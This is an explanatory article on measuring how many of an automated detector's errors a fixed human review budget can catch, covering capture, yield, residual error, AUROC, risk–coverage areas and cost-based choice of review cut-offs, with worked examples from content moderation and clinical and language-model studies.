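# How many of a detector's errors a fixed human review budget can catch

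## What a review budget is and how its catch is counted

A review budget is the share of an automated system's decisions that people have time to check. Organizations need one when a classifier or language model handles more cases than their staff could check, such as comments on a news site, medical images or chatbot answers. The system decides every case, then people check some of its decisions, correct the mistakes they find, and let everything else stand. The share of mistakes this removes depends heavily on which decisions they check.

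Content moderation shows how much material there can be to review. Users published more than 42.2 billion videos on TikTok between April and June 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*, a news item on the company's enforcement report. TikTok removed about 188.3 million of them, and automated systems detected 97.4% of the violations. Reviewing just one video in a hundred would have meant watching more than 4.5 million a day. *Trading nuance for scale*, an analysis of 439 million moderation decisions by eight large platforms in Europe, found that software enforced the vast majority.

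Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe the review process for comment moderation in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*. A classifier gives each comment a probability of being toxic, and a cut-off on that probability determines whether the comment stays or is removed. This automated system is the detector. Each comment also receives a review score, which ranks the detector's decisions from most to least suspect. Moderators review as many comments as they can from the top of the ranking, and the detector's decision is final for the rest.

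Like most work on the subject, Kivlichan and colleagues assume that the moderator is an "oracle" who labels every comment correctly, so every error sent to review is corrected. Real reviewers miss some errors, but this assumption simplifies the initial calculations.

### Counting the catch

An error is a detector output that disagrees with the reference label, the answer the evaluator treats as true. It may be a false alarm (the detector removes a harmless comment) or a miss (it leaves a toxic one up). The error rate, π, is the share of outputs that are errors before any review.

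The error rate depends on the counting rule as well as the detector. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a paper on language models that grade other models' answers, applies two rules to the same 26,710 automated judgments. Counting only verdicts that point in the wrong direction gives 487 errors, or 1.8%. Taking ties into account as well gives 2,035, or 7.6%. The same review queue may therefore look excellent under one rule and ordinary under the other.

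Suppose now that a detector produces 10,000 outputs and 500 of them are errors. Moderators can check 1,000. They take the 1,000 with the highest review scores and find 250 errors among them. The error rate π is 5% and the review budget b is 10%. Three further quantities describe the result:

- Error capture, R(b), is the share of all errors that falls inside the reviewed part. Here it is 250/500, or 50%.
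- Yield, Y(b), is the share of reviewed outputs that are errors. Here it is 250/1,000, or 25%, so the moderators correct one error for every four outputs they read.
- The residual error rate, ρ(b), is the share of unreviewed outputs that are errors. Here it is 250/9,000, or about 2.8%.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison, and the natural one is a random review of the same size. If the moderators draw their 1,000 outputs at random, they can expect to find about 50 errors.

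| | Ranked review | Random review (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in 1,000 reviews | 250 | 50 |
| Error capture | 50% | 10% |
| Yield | 25% | 5% |
| Residual error rate | 2.8% | 5% |

Random review captures a share of the errors equal to the budget and leaves the error rate among the unreviewed outputs unchanged. The ranking in this example therefore captures five times as many errors as random review would. If a 10% budget captures 12% of the errors, the review score adds almost nothing, however many mistakes the moderators correct.

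Papers use different names for these quantities. Kivlichan and colleagues call yield "review efficiency" and show that the combined system's accuracy equals the detector's own accuracy plus the budget times the yield. In the example, that is 95% plus 10% of 25%, or 97.5%. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), which tested ways of finding a language model's wrong answers to mathematics problems, calls capture "error recall". *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the share of wrong answers left unreviewed, which it calls the Wrong-Answer Exposure Ratio. This ratio equals one minus capture, so random review of 20% of answers scores 0.80.

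Capture and yield can rank two results in opposite orders, which is a good reason to report both along with the error rate. Gulati and Wunder trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to rank the model's answers for review. With a budget of 5%, the probe captured 48.7% of the errors that Gemma 3 12B made on a set of school-level word problems, but only 10.1% of those that Llama 3.1 8B made on a harder set. Llama got 49.4% of the harder problems wrong, so reviewing 5% of its answers could catch at most about a tenth of its errors. Gulati and Wunder's figures imply a yield of about 59% for Gemma and nearly 100% for Llama, meaning that almost every Llama answer the probe selected for review was wrong.

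The residual error rate can mislead because it can be calculated over either the unreviewed outputs or all outputs. In the running example, 250 errors remain after review, which is 2.8% of the 9,000 unchecked outputs and 2.5% of all 10,000. The difference is trivial at a budget of 10% but grows quickly at larger budgets. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) reports both versions for a clinical task in which a language model sorted the drug treatments of 136 patients into successive lines of therapy. Clinicians had to review 63 patients to bring errors down to 5% of the whole cohort when they used the study's ranking, and 112 on average when they reviewed patients at random. Five per cent of the cohort is six or seven patients, which is roughly 9% of the 73 left unreviewed under the ranking and about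 a quarter of the 24 left unreviewed under random review.

All of these counts treat every error as an equally good catch. Park and colleagues built a test to show what this leaves out, using 720 answers, half of them wrong by design, and a budget of 144 reviews. Two rankings each caught about 40% of the wrong answers, the most that 144 reviews could catch. Of the errors caught by the ranking based on risk alone, only about 43 could be repaired directly with the available evidence. The other ranking, which also considered how repairable and how serious each error seemed, caught about 102 such errors. Two rankings can therefore catch the same number of errors but do quite different amounts of good. This point doesn't depend on the exact numbers, which come from an artificial test with repair rules that the researchers chose themselves.

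### Checking the alarms and checking the doubtful cases

Moderators can choose their 1,000 comments in different ways, and people often use "human review" for two practices without distinguishing them. One is to check the detector's alarms, which are the comments it has decided to remove. The other is to check the decisions the detector is least certain about, whether it decided to remove the comment or keep it.

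Suppose the 500 errors in the running example consist of 200 false alarms, out of 1,000 alarms in total, and 300 misses among the 9,000 comments the detector let through. Moderators who check every alarm use up the whole budget and restore the 200 harmless comments, so capture is 40%. All 300 misses are still online. More careful moderators, or more of them, would not find any of these misses if they checked only alarms.

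Muric and Minton (2026) explain in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* that an output the system accepts as positive without review can only be correct or a false alarm, while one it rejects without review can only be correct or a miss. A review queue drawn from only one side of the cut-off can therefore catch only the type of error found on that side.

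A queue of doubtful cases draws on both. Kivlichan and colleagues use the review score p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a comment is toxic. The score is highest at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero at either end. With the cut-off at 0.5, a comment at 0.45 stays up and a comment at 0.55 comes down, yet the two have the same review score and enter the queue together. A comment at 0.98 waits far below them. (So does a toxic comment to which the detector gives 0.02, and errors of that sort are a serious weakness of the method.)

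The other ranking in their experiments sorts comments by p itself, most toxic first, which was a common practice on real platforms. With a small budget, reviewers using this ranking see only alarms, because it places every comment above the cut-off ahead of those the detector let through. The uncertainty ranking gave the better combined system across a variety of models and review budgets, and the authors report that its yield was more than 30 percentage points higher. At large budgets, however, the toxicity ranking had the higher yield. They suggest this is probably because false alarms outnumber misses in this kind of classification, so a long enough list of alarms contains a great many errors. Even at those budgets, the toxicity ranking produced the worse overall system by their main measure. They also warn that it tends to reduce false alarms while potentially leaving more misses in place.

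The distinction matters when reading the figures that platforms publish. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the European Union without human review in the second half of 2025, and that TikTok put the precision of those decisions at 97.6%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. It doesn't measure how many violating videos the systems missed, and a platform could raise it by removing only the most blatant material. TikTok also reinstated around 6.3 million videos after successful appeals in the second quarter of 2026, according to allAfrica. Appeals reveal wrongful removals but not misses, because people whose violating videos stay up have reason to keep quiet. Finding out how many violations were missed requires searching the cases that nobody has checked.

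### Two meanings of "coverage"

Some authors call error capture "error coverage", which is easy to confuse with an older use of "coverage" in research on selective classification, where classifiers may abstain when they are unsure. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines coverage as the share of cases on which the classifier does not abstain. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on language models that judge scientific claims, still uses the word in that sense.

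If every abstention goes to a person, coverage in this literature is one minus the review budget. The running example has a coverage of 90% and an error capture of 50%, so a reader who confuses the two will think the review is nearly twice as effective as it is. Sending more cases to people lowers coverage but never lowers error capture.

When loss is measured by counting mistakes, "selective risk" is the error rate among the cases that the classifier decides, which is the same as the residual error rate. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* reports risk at coverages of 0.8 and 0.9, which correspond to review budgets of 20% and 10%. The detector in the running example would be a point on such a curve at coverage 0.9 and risk 0.028.

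### Ranking quality and calibration

Papers often describe a review score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct output, with a tie counting as half. A score that sorts at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The running example has 500 errors and 9,500 correct outputs, which make 4.75 million pairs of one error and one correct output, and the AUROC is the share of those pairs that the score puts in the right order.

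A detector also has an AUROC for its original job, which measures how often a toxic comment gets a higher toxicity probability than a harmless one. Kivlichan and colleagues measure the two abilities separately, and a model that is good at detecting toxicity is not necessarily the best at ranking its own errors. The AUROC over errors is the relevant one for a review budget.

AUROC covers the whole ranking, most of which no reviewer will ever see. Gulati and Wunder compared their probe with a simpler score, the probability that the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether its own answer is correct. On one set of answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the simpler score had an AUROC of 0.873 and the probe 0.858, too small a difference to tell from their data which was better by that measure. With a budget of 5%, the probe caught 40.2% of the errors and the simpler score 30.8%, an advantage that someone comparing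 only their AUROCs would have missed.

Calibration is a different property, which a detector has if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In Muric and Minton's example, 95% of the cases that receive a probability of 0.95 are positive. Calibrated probabilities let an operator estimate how many errors to expect on either side of a cut-off before anyone has checked, but they do not guarantee a useful queue. A system that attached 95% confidence to each of its 10,000 outputs in the running example would be calibrated, since 95% of them are correct, but all the outputs would tie and reviewers would in effect be checking a random sample.

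A review queue can be useful even if its scores aren't calibrated. With a fixed number of reviews, only the order of the scores matters, as Gulati and Wunder point out, and any transformation that preserves the order selects the same outputs. Halving every review score would remove any literal meaning the numbers had but leave the queue unchanged. The transformation has to apply to the review score itself, though, and not to the toxicity probabilities from which p(1 − p) is computed. Halving those would move a comment from 0.9 to 0.45, and so from the cases the detector is confident about to the top of the queue. Kivlichan and colleagues found that the Brier score, a standard measure of how close stated probabilities come to the true labels, was a poor guide to how well a detector and its moderators performed together.

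## The mathematics of error capture at a fixed budget

Capture, yield and the residual error rate all depend on the number of errors that reviewers find. Anyone who knows the error rate and the budget can calculate any two of these measures from the third.

Suppose a detector produces N outputs, πN of them errors, and people review bN outputs. A review that captures a share R(b) of the errors finds πN × R(b) of them. Dividing by the number of reviewed outputs gives the yield:

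Y(b) = πR(b) / b

The review leaves πN × (1 − R(b)) errors among N × (1 − b) unreviewed outputs, so the residual error rate is:

ρ(b) = π(1 − R(b)) / (1 − b)

In the running example, π is 0.05, b is 0.10 and R(b) is 0.50. The yield is 0.05 × 0.50 / 0.10 = 0.25, and the residual error rate is 0.05 × 0.50 / 0.90, or about 0.028. Both match the direct counts.

Dividing the yield by the error rate gives R(b)/b, which measures how many times better the queue is at catching errors than a random sample of the same size. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of uncertainty scores for a system that assesses brain tumours, calls this kind of ratio "lift" and notes that random ranking would give a lift of 1. The running example has a lift of 5.

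Gulati and Wunder conclude from the residual formula that, once the error rate and budget are fixed, capture determines the residual error rate exactly, so improvements in the two are not separate results. They also conclude that the same gain in capture lowers the residual error rate more when errors are more common, by π/(1 − b) points for each extra point of capture. At a 10% budget, ten more points of capture lower it by about 0.6 points if 5% of outputs are wrong, and by about 4.4 points if 40% are. Comparing scores by residual error rate is therefore fair only if they were tested on the same outputs.

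### The capture ceiling

Reviewers can't find more errors than exist, and they can't find more errors than the number of outputs they read. The number of errors found is therefore at most πN or bN, whichever is smaller. Dividing by πN gives the capture ceiling:

R(b) ≤ min(1, b/π)

The running example has 1,000 reviews for 500 errors, so its ceiling is 100%, and a better ranking could in principle double the catch. But suppose half of the 10,000 outputs are wrong and people can review only 5% of them. Even if all 500 reviewed outputs are errors, the review catches only 500 of 5,000, so the maximum possible capture is 10%. For the same reason, the 10.1% of Llama's errors that Gulati and Wunder's probe captured was close to the best possible.

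Even with a perfect ranking, a system can still have a very high error rate after review. In the half-wrong example, 4,500 errors remain among the 9,500 unreviewed outputs, a residual error rate of 47.4%. When the budget b is smaller than the error rate π, the residual error rate can't fall below (π − b)/(1 − b).

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, apply the same limit to systems that suggest diagnoses for rare diseases. If a system is right on a share p of all cases and answers a share c of them, its accuracy on the answered cases is at most min(1, p/c). Eight small language models put the right disease first in at most 4.6% of ultra-rare cases. If doctors reviewed 90% of such cases and a model answered only the 10% it was most confident about, its accuracy on that 10% couldn't exceed 46%, even with a perfect confidence ranking. A hospital that required 50% would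 need a more accurate model or a lower target, because reordering the same answers doesn't make more of them correct. Jiang and colleagues recommend checking this limit before comparing confidence scores.

The limit also implies that people must review at least (π − t)/(1 − t) of the outputs to bring the residual error rate down to a target t. Going from 5% to 1% requires reviewing at least 4% of the outputs, even if every reviewed output is an error. In the running example, using the ranking to choose 10% of the outputs for review lowered the rate only to 2.8%.

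### The best possible queue

Nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong, so a review score can at best give the true probability that each output is wrong, given the available information. Ranking outputs by that probability provably gives the highest expected capture.

The number of errors that reviewers can expect to find is the sum of the error probabilities of the outputs they read. Suppose their queue includes an output with a 10% chance of being wrong and omits one with a 30% chance. Swapping the two raises the expected catch by 0.2 errors without adding a review. Swaps like this can raise the expected catch until the queue contains the outputs with the highest error probabilities. This queue also captures the largest share of the expected total number of errors, because that total doesn't depend on which outputs people read.

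This best queue usually falls short of the capture ceiling. If every output had the same chance of being wrong, no ranking would beat random review on average, however high the ceiling. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the shortfall from a perfect ordering into five parts: noise that no model could remove, the model's own limits, ranking mistakes, too little data, and a remainder that includes changes in the data after training.

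Recalibration can't improve the review queue if it preserves the order of the scores. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, temperature scaling, a common method that adjusts a model's confidence with a single constant, improved calibration but not ranking. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a longer work that contains the same result, adds that only calibrators that can change the order, for example by using features of the input, reduced the ranking part of the shortfall.

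Moderators need a rule for ties, because the cut-off can fall inside a group of outputs with the same score. Suppose 800 outputs rank above such a group and contain 230 errors, while the group itself has 400 outputs and 40 errors. After checking the first 800, the moderators have 200 reviews left, enough for half the group. If they choose at random, they will find 20 more errors on average, for a total of 250. If they follow the software's sort order, the total could be anything from 230 to 270. Gulati and Wunder report the average over random choices, which makes the figure reproducible.

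### Forecasting the catch

Calibration matters when an operator wants to predict how many errors review will catch. Suppose the stated error probabilities average 25% over the 1,000 outputs in the queue and 2.8% over the other 9,000. If those probabilities are calibrated, the operator can expect about 250 errors in the queue and about 250 outside it. Halving every probability would cut the predicted catch to 125.

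The probabilities have to be right on each side of the cut-off. If they averaged 35% in the queue and 1.7% elsewhere, they would still imply the correct total of about 500 errors but would overstate the catch by 100. For this reason, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures calibration at the settings an operator might use. It takes a range of target error rates for the answers a language model gives without abstaining, tunes the cut-off to each target, and records how much the error rate on test data differs from that target.

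None of this works without labelled examples. Jiang and colleagues prove that the scores alone can't settle which of two confidence scores selects better, and their argument carries over to review queues. Suppose half of all outputs are wrong, people can review half, and two scores, X and Y, are independent. In one case, the errors are exactly the half of outputs that X ranks as more suspect. In the other, they are exactly the half that Y ranks as more suspect. The error rate and the distribution of scores are the same in both cases, so an operator who has only the scores can't tell which case applies. Yet reviewing by X catches every error in the first case and only half of them in the second.

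### AUROC is an average over every budget

AUROC also depends only on order, and papers report it far more often than capture at a stated budget. Gulati and Wunder prove an exact relation between the two:

average of R(b) over all budgets from 0 to 1 = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC

The reason is easiest to see by choosing the budget at random. Pick any output and let the review stop there, then pick an error at random and ask whether the review reached it. Averaged over all stopping points, the chance that it did is the average capture. With probability π the stopping point is itself an error, and two randomly chosen errors are equally likely to come in either order, so the chance is one half. With probability 1 − π the stopping point is a correct output, and the chance that an error ranks ahead of a correct output is the AUROC. Adding the two cases gives the formula. (In a finite set the review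 can stop at the chosen error itself, which adds 1/(2N) to the average. For 10,000 outputs that is 0.00005.)

With an error rate of 5%, capture averaged over all budgets is 50% for a random ranking and 97.5% for a perfect one. This average gives a budget of 80% as much weight as one of 5%, which is a problem for anyone with a small budget.

Two invented review scores show how much this can hide. Both rank the same 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are errors. Score A ranks 250 of the errors at the very top and scatters the other 250 at random among the remaining outputs. Score B spreads all 500 errors evenly among the half of the correct outputs that it ranks as most suspect.

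A and B both have an AUROC of 0.75. Under A, half of the errors outrank every correct output, and the other half outrank a randomly chosen correct output half the time, which averages to 0.75. Under B, every error outranks the less suspect half of the correct outputs and, on average, half of the rest, which also gives 0.75.

With a 5% budget, reviewers read 500 outputs. Under A, the first 250 are all errors. The next 250 are in effect a random sample of the remaining 9,750 outputs, which contain 250 errors, so they add about 6. Reviewers therefore catch about 256 errors, or 51% of them. Under B, the top of the ranking mixes 500 errors with 4,750 correct outputs, so reviewers catch about 48 errors, or 9.5%.

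| Budget | Capture, score A | Capture, score B | Capture, random review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51.3% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 53.8% | 19.0% | 10% |
| 20% | 59.0% | 38.1% | 20% |
| 35% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 35% |
| 52.5% | 75.6% | 100% | 52.5% |

Which score is better depends on the budget. Score A behaves like a signal that identifies one kind of mistake with certainty and ranks the rest at random. Its yield drops from 100% to 2.6% after the first 250 reviews, so extra staff would catch few more errors. Score B is nearly useless to a small team, but a team that can check just over half of the outputs would catch every error with it. The average capture over all budgets is 73.75% for both scores, as the identity requires.

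### Risk–coverage curves and the area under them

The risk–coverage curve contains the same information. It plots the residual error rate against coverage, with one point for each budget. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the curve as representing every solution available to someone who has a given classifier and score and must meet a fixed coverage.

At full coverage, where people review nothing, the residual error rate is 5% under both A and B. Under A it falls to 2.6% by a budget of 2.5% and stays there however much the budget grows. Under B it falls slowly, is still 4.8% at a budget of 5%, and reaches zero at a budget of 52.5%.

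Researchers often summarize the curve with one number, the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). It is the average residual error rate over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. Random ranking gives an AURC equal to the error rate, here 5%. Score A has an AURC of about 2.6% and score B about 1.6%. B is better by this measure, but it catches less than a fifth as many errors as A when people can review 5% of outputs.

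Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to AURC on different grounds. They argue that the residual error rate is the right figure for a patient whose diagnosis the system has already accepted, because it gives the chance that an accepted output is wrong, but that it should not be averaged over all cut-offs. When coverage is very low, the system has accepted only a handful of outputs, so a single error among them produces a very high error rate. The average therefore depends far too much on a few high-confidence errors.

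*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact weights. AURC is the average loss with each output weighted by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of outputs with equal or lower confidence. An error in the middle of the confidence ranking has a weight of 0.69, while an error with higher confidence than 99% of outputs has a weight of 4.6, nearly seven times as much.

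Traub and colleagues show this effect in a comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One method classified images more accurately and ranked its errors better than its rival, but scored worse on AURC because of a few high-confidence failures among its 446. The images behind such failures were highly ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may magnify mistakes in the test data as well as in the detector.

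Their replacement averages a different quantity, the share of all outputs that are both wrong and unreviewed, which equals π(1 − R(b)). The denominator stays the same at every budget, so one confident error can no longer dominate. Traub and colleagues call the average over all budgets the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC) and derive its formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½(1 − accuracy)²

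Accuracy here is the detector's accuracy before review, 1 − π. Substituting π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC for the average capture in Gulati and Wunder's identity, AUGRC = π × (1 − average capture), gives the same formula. Better accuracy or a better AUROC always improves AUGRC, but not always AURC. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

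For someone with one fixed budget, though, AUGRC has the same weakness as AUROC. Two scores that rank the same detector's outputs have the same accuracy, so AUGRC puts them in the same order as AUROC does. Scores A and B both have an AUGRC of 0.0131. Reporting AUGRC alongside AUROC for one detector therefore adds no evidence about which score makes the better queue. Traub and colleagues propose AUGRC for developing and benchmarking methods, and treat evaluating a particular application at a chosen cut-off as a separate task.

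### Later replies

Researchers still use AURC. Zhou and colleagues discuss the criticism but keep the measure. They show that estimates from a finite sample approach its true value as the sample grows, and that it can serve as a training objective. Fine-tuning image classifiers to minimise AURC generally lowered it more than standard training did. These results show that AURC is usable in practice, but they don't answer the objection about confident errors. That objection is clearest in the weights that Zhou and colleagues derive.

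Some authors rescale AURC to make it easier to interpret. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, reports a relative AURC that is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. But Traub and colleagues had already pointed out that such a rescaling is linear in AURC, so it keeps AURC's excessive weight on confident errors.

An AURC can also be ambiguous unless its author states the range of coverage. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a reproduction of earlier work on language models' reasoning, found that the original study hadn't stated the range. The original gave two signals the same AURC of 0.311, which would make sense if the area stopped at 73.7% coverage. But a perfect ranking would score about 0.01 over that range, which is hard to reconcile with the original's figure of 0.068. The reproduction calculated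 the area both ways and warned against comparing AURC between systems with different error rates.

*UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have errors at the same positions in their rankings, and so the same AURC, even though one system's errors do more harm. The proof covers any measure calculated only from the positions of the errors, including capture at a fixed budget.

Using an area can still be reasonable, since an operator may not know next year's staffing and a developer may be building a score for many users with different budgets. Capture at one small budget can also be noisy. One of Gulati and Wunder's test sets contained only 80 errors, so a measured capture of 49% is compatible with a true value from about 38% to 60%. An area uses the whole ranking, so it depends less on the few errors near one cut-off.

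But that steadiness comes from including budgets the operator will never use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out that a score that leads at coverages of 50% to 70% but trails at 80% can have the better area and still be the wrong choice for someone working at 80%. The paper reports such a case in its own experiments. *ShiftGuard* (2026), on image classification, reports AURC and the error rate at four fixed coverages, which correspond to review budgets of 50%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

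A compromise is to average over only the plausible budgets. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where some range of coverage is irrelevant. *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors* (2023) had similarly already plotted the errors captured at successive budgets and taken the area only up to the largest review set reached. Over budgets from 0 to 10%, score A captures an average of 45% of the errors and score B captures 9.5%.

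## How the operating point is chosen

The operating point is the cut-off, or pair of cut-offs, that determines which outputs go to review. An organization can choose it in three ways. It can fix the workload and accept the errors that remain. It can fix the error rate it will tolerate and find staff for the resulting workload. Or it can assign costs to errors and reviews and minimize the total.

These choices go back to early research on machines that may decline to answer, such as Chow (1957), which assigned weights to a character-reading machine's errors, rejections and correct readings. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow derived the best rule both for a fixed penalty per rejection and for a cap on the share of rejections. The cap suits cases where nobody can set a precise penalty but people can process only a limited number of rejections. *Learning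 When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) describes the remaining option, which is to answer as many cases as possible while keeping accuracy on the answered cases above a minimum.

If the error probabilities are accurate, all three approaches put the same outputs at the front of the queue. They differ in where the queue stops and what the organization needs to know.

| What is fixed | What the organization needs to know | What changes when cases get harder |
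|---|---|---|
| Workload | The order of the review scores | The errors left unreviewed |
| Tolerated error | Correct labels for a random sample | The number of reviews |
| Prices | Error probabilities, cost of a review, loss per error | Both |

### A fixed share or a fixed score

A team with a fixed workload can sort each day's outputs by score and review the top share b, which is called a quantile cut-off. Many systems instead review every output whose score exceeds a fixed value, such as an error probability of 0.2. The two rules can select the same outputs on an ordinary day but very different ones when the incoming cases change.

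Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 daily comments usually score above 0.2, and a contentious news story raises that number to 1,800. With the fixed cut-off, the team has 80% more comments to review. The quantile cut-off still selects 1,000, but 800 comments that would usually be reviewed are left unchecked. On a quiet day with only 400 comments above 0.2, the quantile cut-off also selects 600 that would usually go through without review.

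*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) illustrates how much the workload can vary. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, labelled three sets of texts and stated its confidence in each label. Under one of the rules tested, experts labelled every text for which the model's stated uncertainty was at least 10%. The last column below divides the wrong labels by the share of texts left to the model.

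| Task | Texts sent to experts | Wrong labels, as a share of all texts | Wrong labels, as a share of texts left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 82% | 3.0% | 17% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 37% | 10.1% | 16% |
| Misinformation | 50% | 7.1% | 14% |

The same cut-off sent experts 37% of the texts in one task and 82% in another. It didn't keep the error rate among the accepted texts below 10%, even though the model's stated confidence was above 90% for each one. Lowering the cut-off to 5% raised the experts' share of the misinformation task from 50% to 97%, probably because the confidence scores that language models give tend to be round numbers.

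A site can't rank a full day's comments until the day is over, so it can't apply an exact quantile cut-off to comments as they arrive. It can instead use the score that the desired share of recent comments exceeded, and update it regularly. Changes in the comments themselves then affect the workload more than chance does. If 10,000 independent comments each have a 10% chance of exceeding the cut-off, the daily number of reviews has a standard deviation of only 30.

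### Two cut-offs for doubtful cases

A detector that gives each case a probability needs two cut-offs if people are going to check its doubtful decisions. In Muric and Minton's method, the system rejects cases below the lower cut-off, accepts those at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person. The operator supplies a review budget and an objective, and the method looks for the pair of cut-offs that best meets the objective within that budget.

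Accuracy is highest when moderators review a band of scores centred on 0.5. If a comment has a calibrated probability p of being toxic, the detector picks the likelier label, so without review its chance of being wrong is the smaller of p and 1 − p. A perfect reviewer would remove that chance of error, which is 0.5 at p = 0.5, 0.3 at p = 0.3 or 0.7, and 0.05 at p = 0.05 or 0.95. Moderators should therefore start at 0.5 and work outwards until they run out of time. The distribution of scores determines the band's width but not its centre.

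Muric and Minton's formal objective doesn't quite match this argument. It counts only true positives, which a system could maximise by accepting every case without review. The result for 0.5 requires counting all correct decisions, which they mention as an alternative.

The band moves if the objective is F1, a common measure of how well a detector finds positive cases:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

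F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. If a doubtful case has probability p of being real, accepting it instead of rejecting it adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if p is greater than half the current F1. The best single cut-off for p is therefore half the F1 achieved at that cut-off, so it can never be above 0.5.

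By the same calculation, the value of reviewing a case is proportional to (2 − F)p if the system would have rejected it and to F(1 − p) if the system would have accepted it. If F is 0.8, the value peaks at p = 0.4 and falls faster below that point than above it. A case at 0.30 is worth as much as one at 0.55, so the best band might run from 0.30 to 0.55. A band of the same width centred on 0.5 would run from about 0.375 to 0.625, which includes cases at 0.60 but leaves out more valuable ones at 0.35.

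Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases with scores concentrated near 0 and 1. With 20% of the cases reviewed, the best F1 they could reach was about 0.93, and further reviews brought diminishing returns. On scores from their own system for matching database records, they estimated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs reviewed. This second figure is an untested forecast, because they had no correct labels for those pairs. They calculated it from the scores, assuming that the scores were calibrated and the reviewers made no mistakes.

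### Putting a price on errors and reviews

The loss-based approach starts from a rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). The rule assigns a loss of 1 to an error and a loss of λ to a rejection, which here means passing the case to a person. The system should reject a case whenever the chance of misclassifying it is greater than λ. With two possible labels, λ must be below 0.5 for the rule to reject anything, because the more likely label has at most a 50% chance of being wrong.

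Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the share of cases rejected at each cut-off. Suppose lowering the cut-off from an error probability of 0.08 to 0.07 sends 200 more outputs to review. Those outputs have error probabilities of about 0.075, so the change removes about 15 errors from the unreviewed outputs. Adding up such steps gives the number of errors left unreviewed at any cut-off, without any new labels.

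*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate cut-offs for different classes. For example, if a detector is overconfident about harmless comments but not about toxic ones, a stricter cut-off for the harmless ones can partly compensate for this.

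Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, adds reviewer error to the calculation. The paper is theoretical and concerns software that reads documents such as invoices and bank statements. Let q be the probability that an output is correct, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review, and e the probability that the output is wrong after review. Accepting the output without review has an expected loss of (1 − q)L. Reviewing it costs c + eL. Review is cheaper when

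c + eL < (1 − q)L

and dividing by L and rearranging gives

q < 1 − e − c/L

Suppose a review costs 2, an error costs 40, and 2% of reviewed outputs are still wrong. The cut-off probability of being correct is 1 − 0.02 − 2/40 = 0.93, where accepting and reviewing both have an expected cost of 2.8. An output with a 90% chance of being correct has an expected cost of 4 if accepted and 2.8 if reviewed, so people should review it. One with a 97% chance has an expected cost of only 1.2 if accepted, so they should accept it without review.

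The cut-off depends heavily on the loss from an error. It rises to 0.975 when the loss is 400, but when the loss is 2, no output is worth reviewing. A single confidence cut-off for every field on an invoice is therefore hard to justify, since a wrong payment total does more damage than a misspelt description. With e = 0 and λ = c/L, the formula reduces to Chow's rule.

The formula gives every reviewed output the same chance of ending up wrong, regardless of its initial reliability. Review would therefore make an output that was 99% likely to be correct less reliable. That can happen if reviewers change correct answers. If they only overlook errors, a detection rate r fits better, and review is worthwhile when r(1 − q)L is greater than c. With r = 0.8 and a loss of 40, the cut-off is about 0.94, almost the same as before. With a loss of 400, it is 0.994 instead of 0.975, which could mean many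 more reviews. An organization whose errors cause large losses therefore needs to know whether its reviewers change correct answers or only overlook errors.

### What one more review is worth

An operator who has set these prices can also use the marginal yield, the chance that the next output in the queue is an error, to tell whether a fixed budget is too small or too large. With a review cost of 2, a loss of 40 and e = 0.02, reviewing should stop when the marginal yield falls to 7%.

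The average yield can be misleading. With score A from the earlier comparison, the first 250 outputs reviewed contain 250 errors, and the next 250 contain only about 6. A team that reads all 500 has a high average yield of 51%. But the second 250 reviews cost 500 and prevent losses of only about 250, even if the reviewers are perfect, so the team should have stopped after the first 250.

A budget can also be too small. If reviewers run out of time while the marginal yield is still 15%, the next review would cost 2 and cut the expected loss from 6 to 0.8, for a net gain of 3.2. A manager can use that figure to judge whether more staff would pay for themselves.

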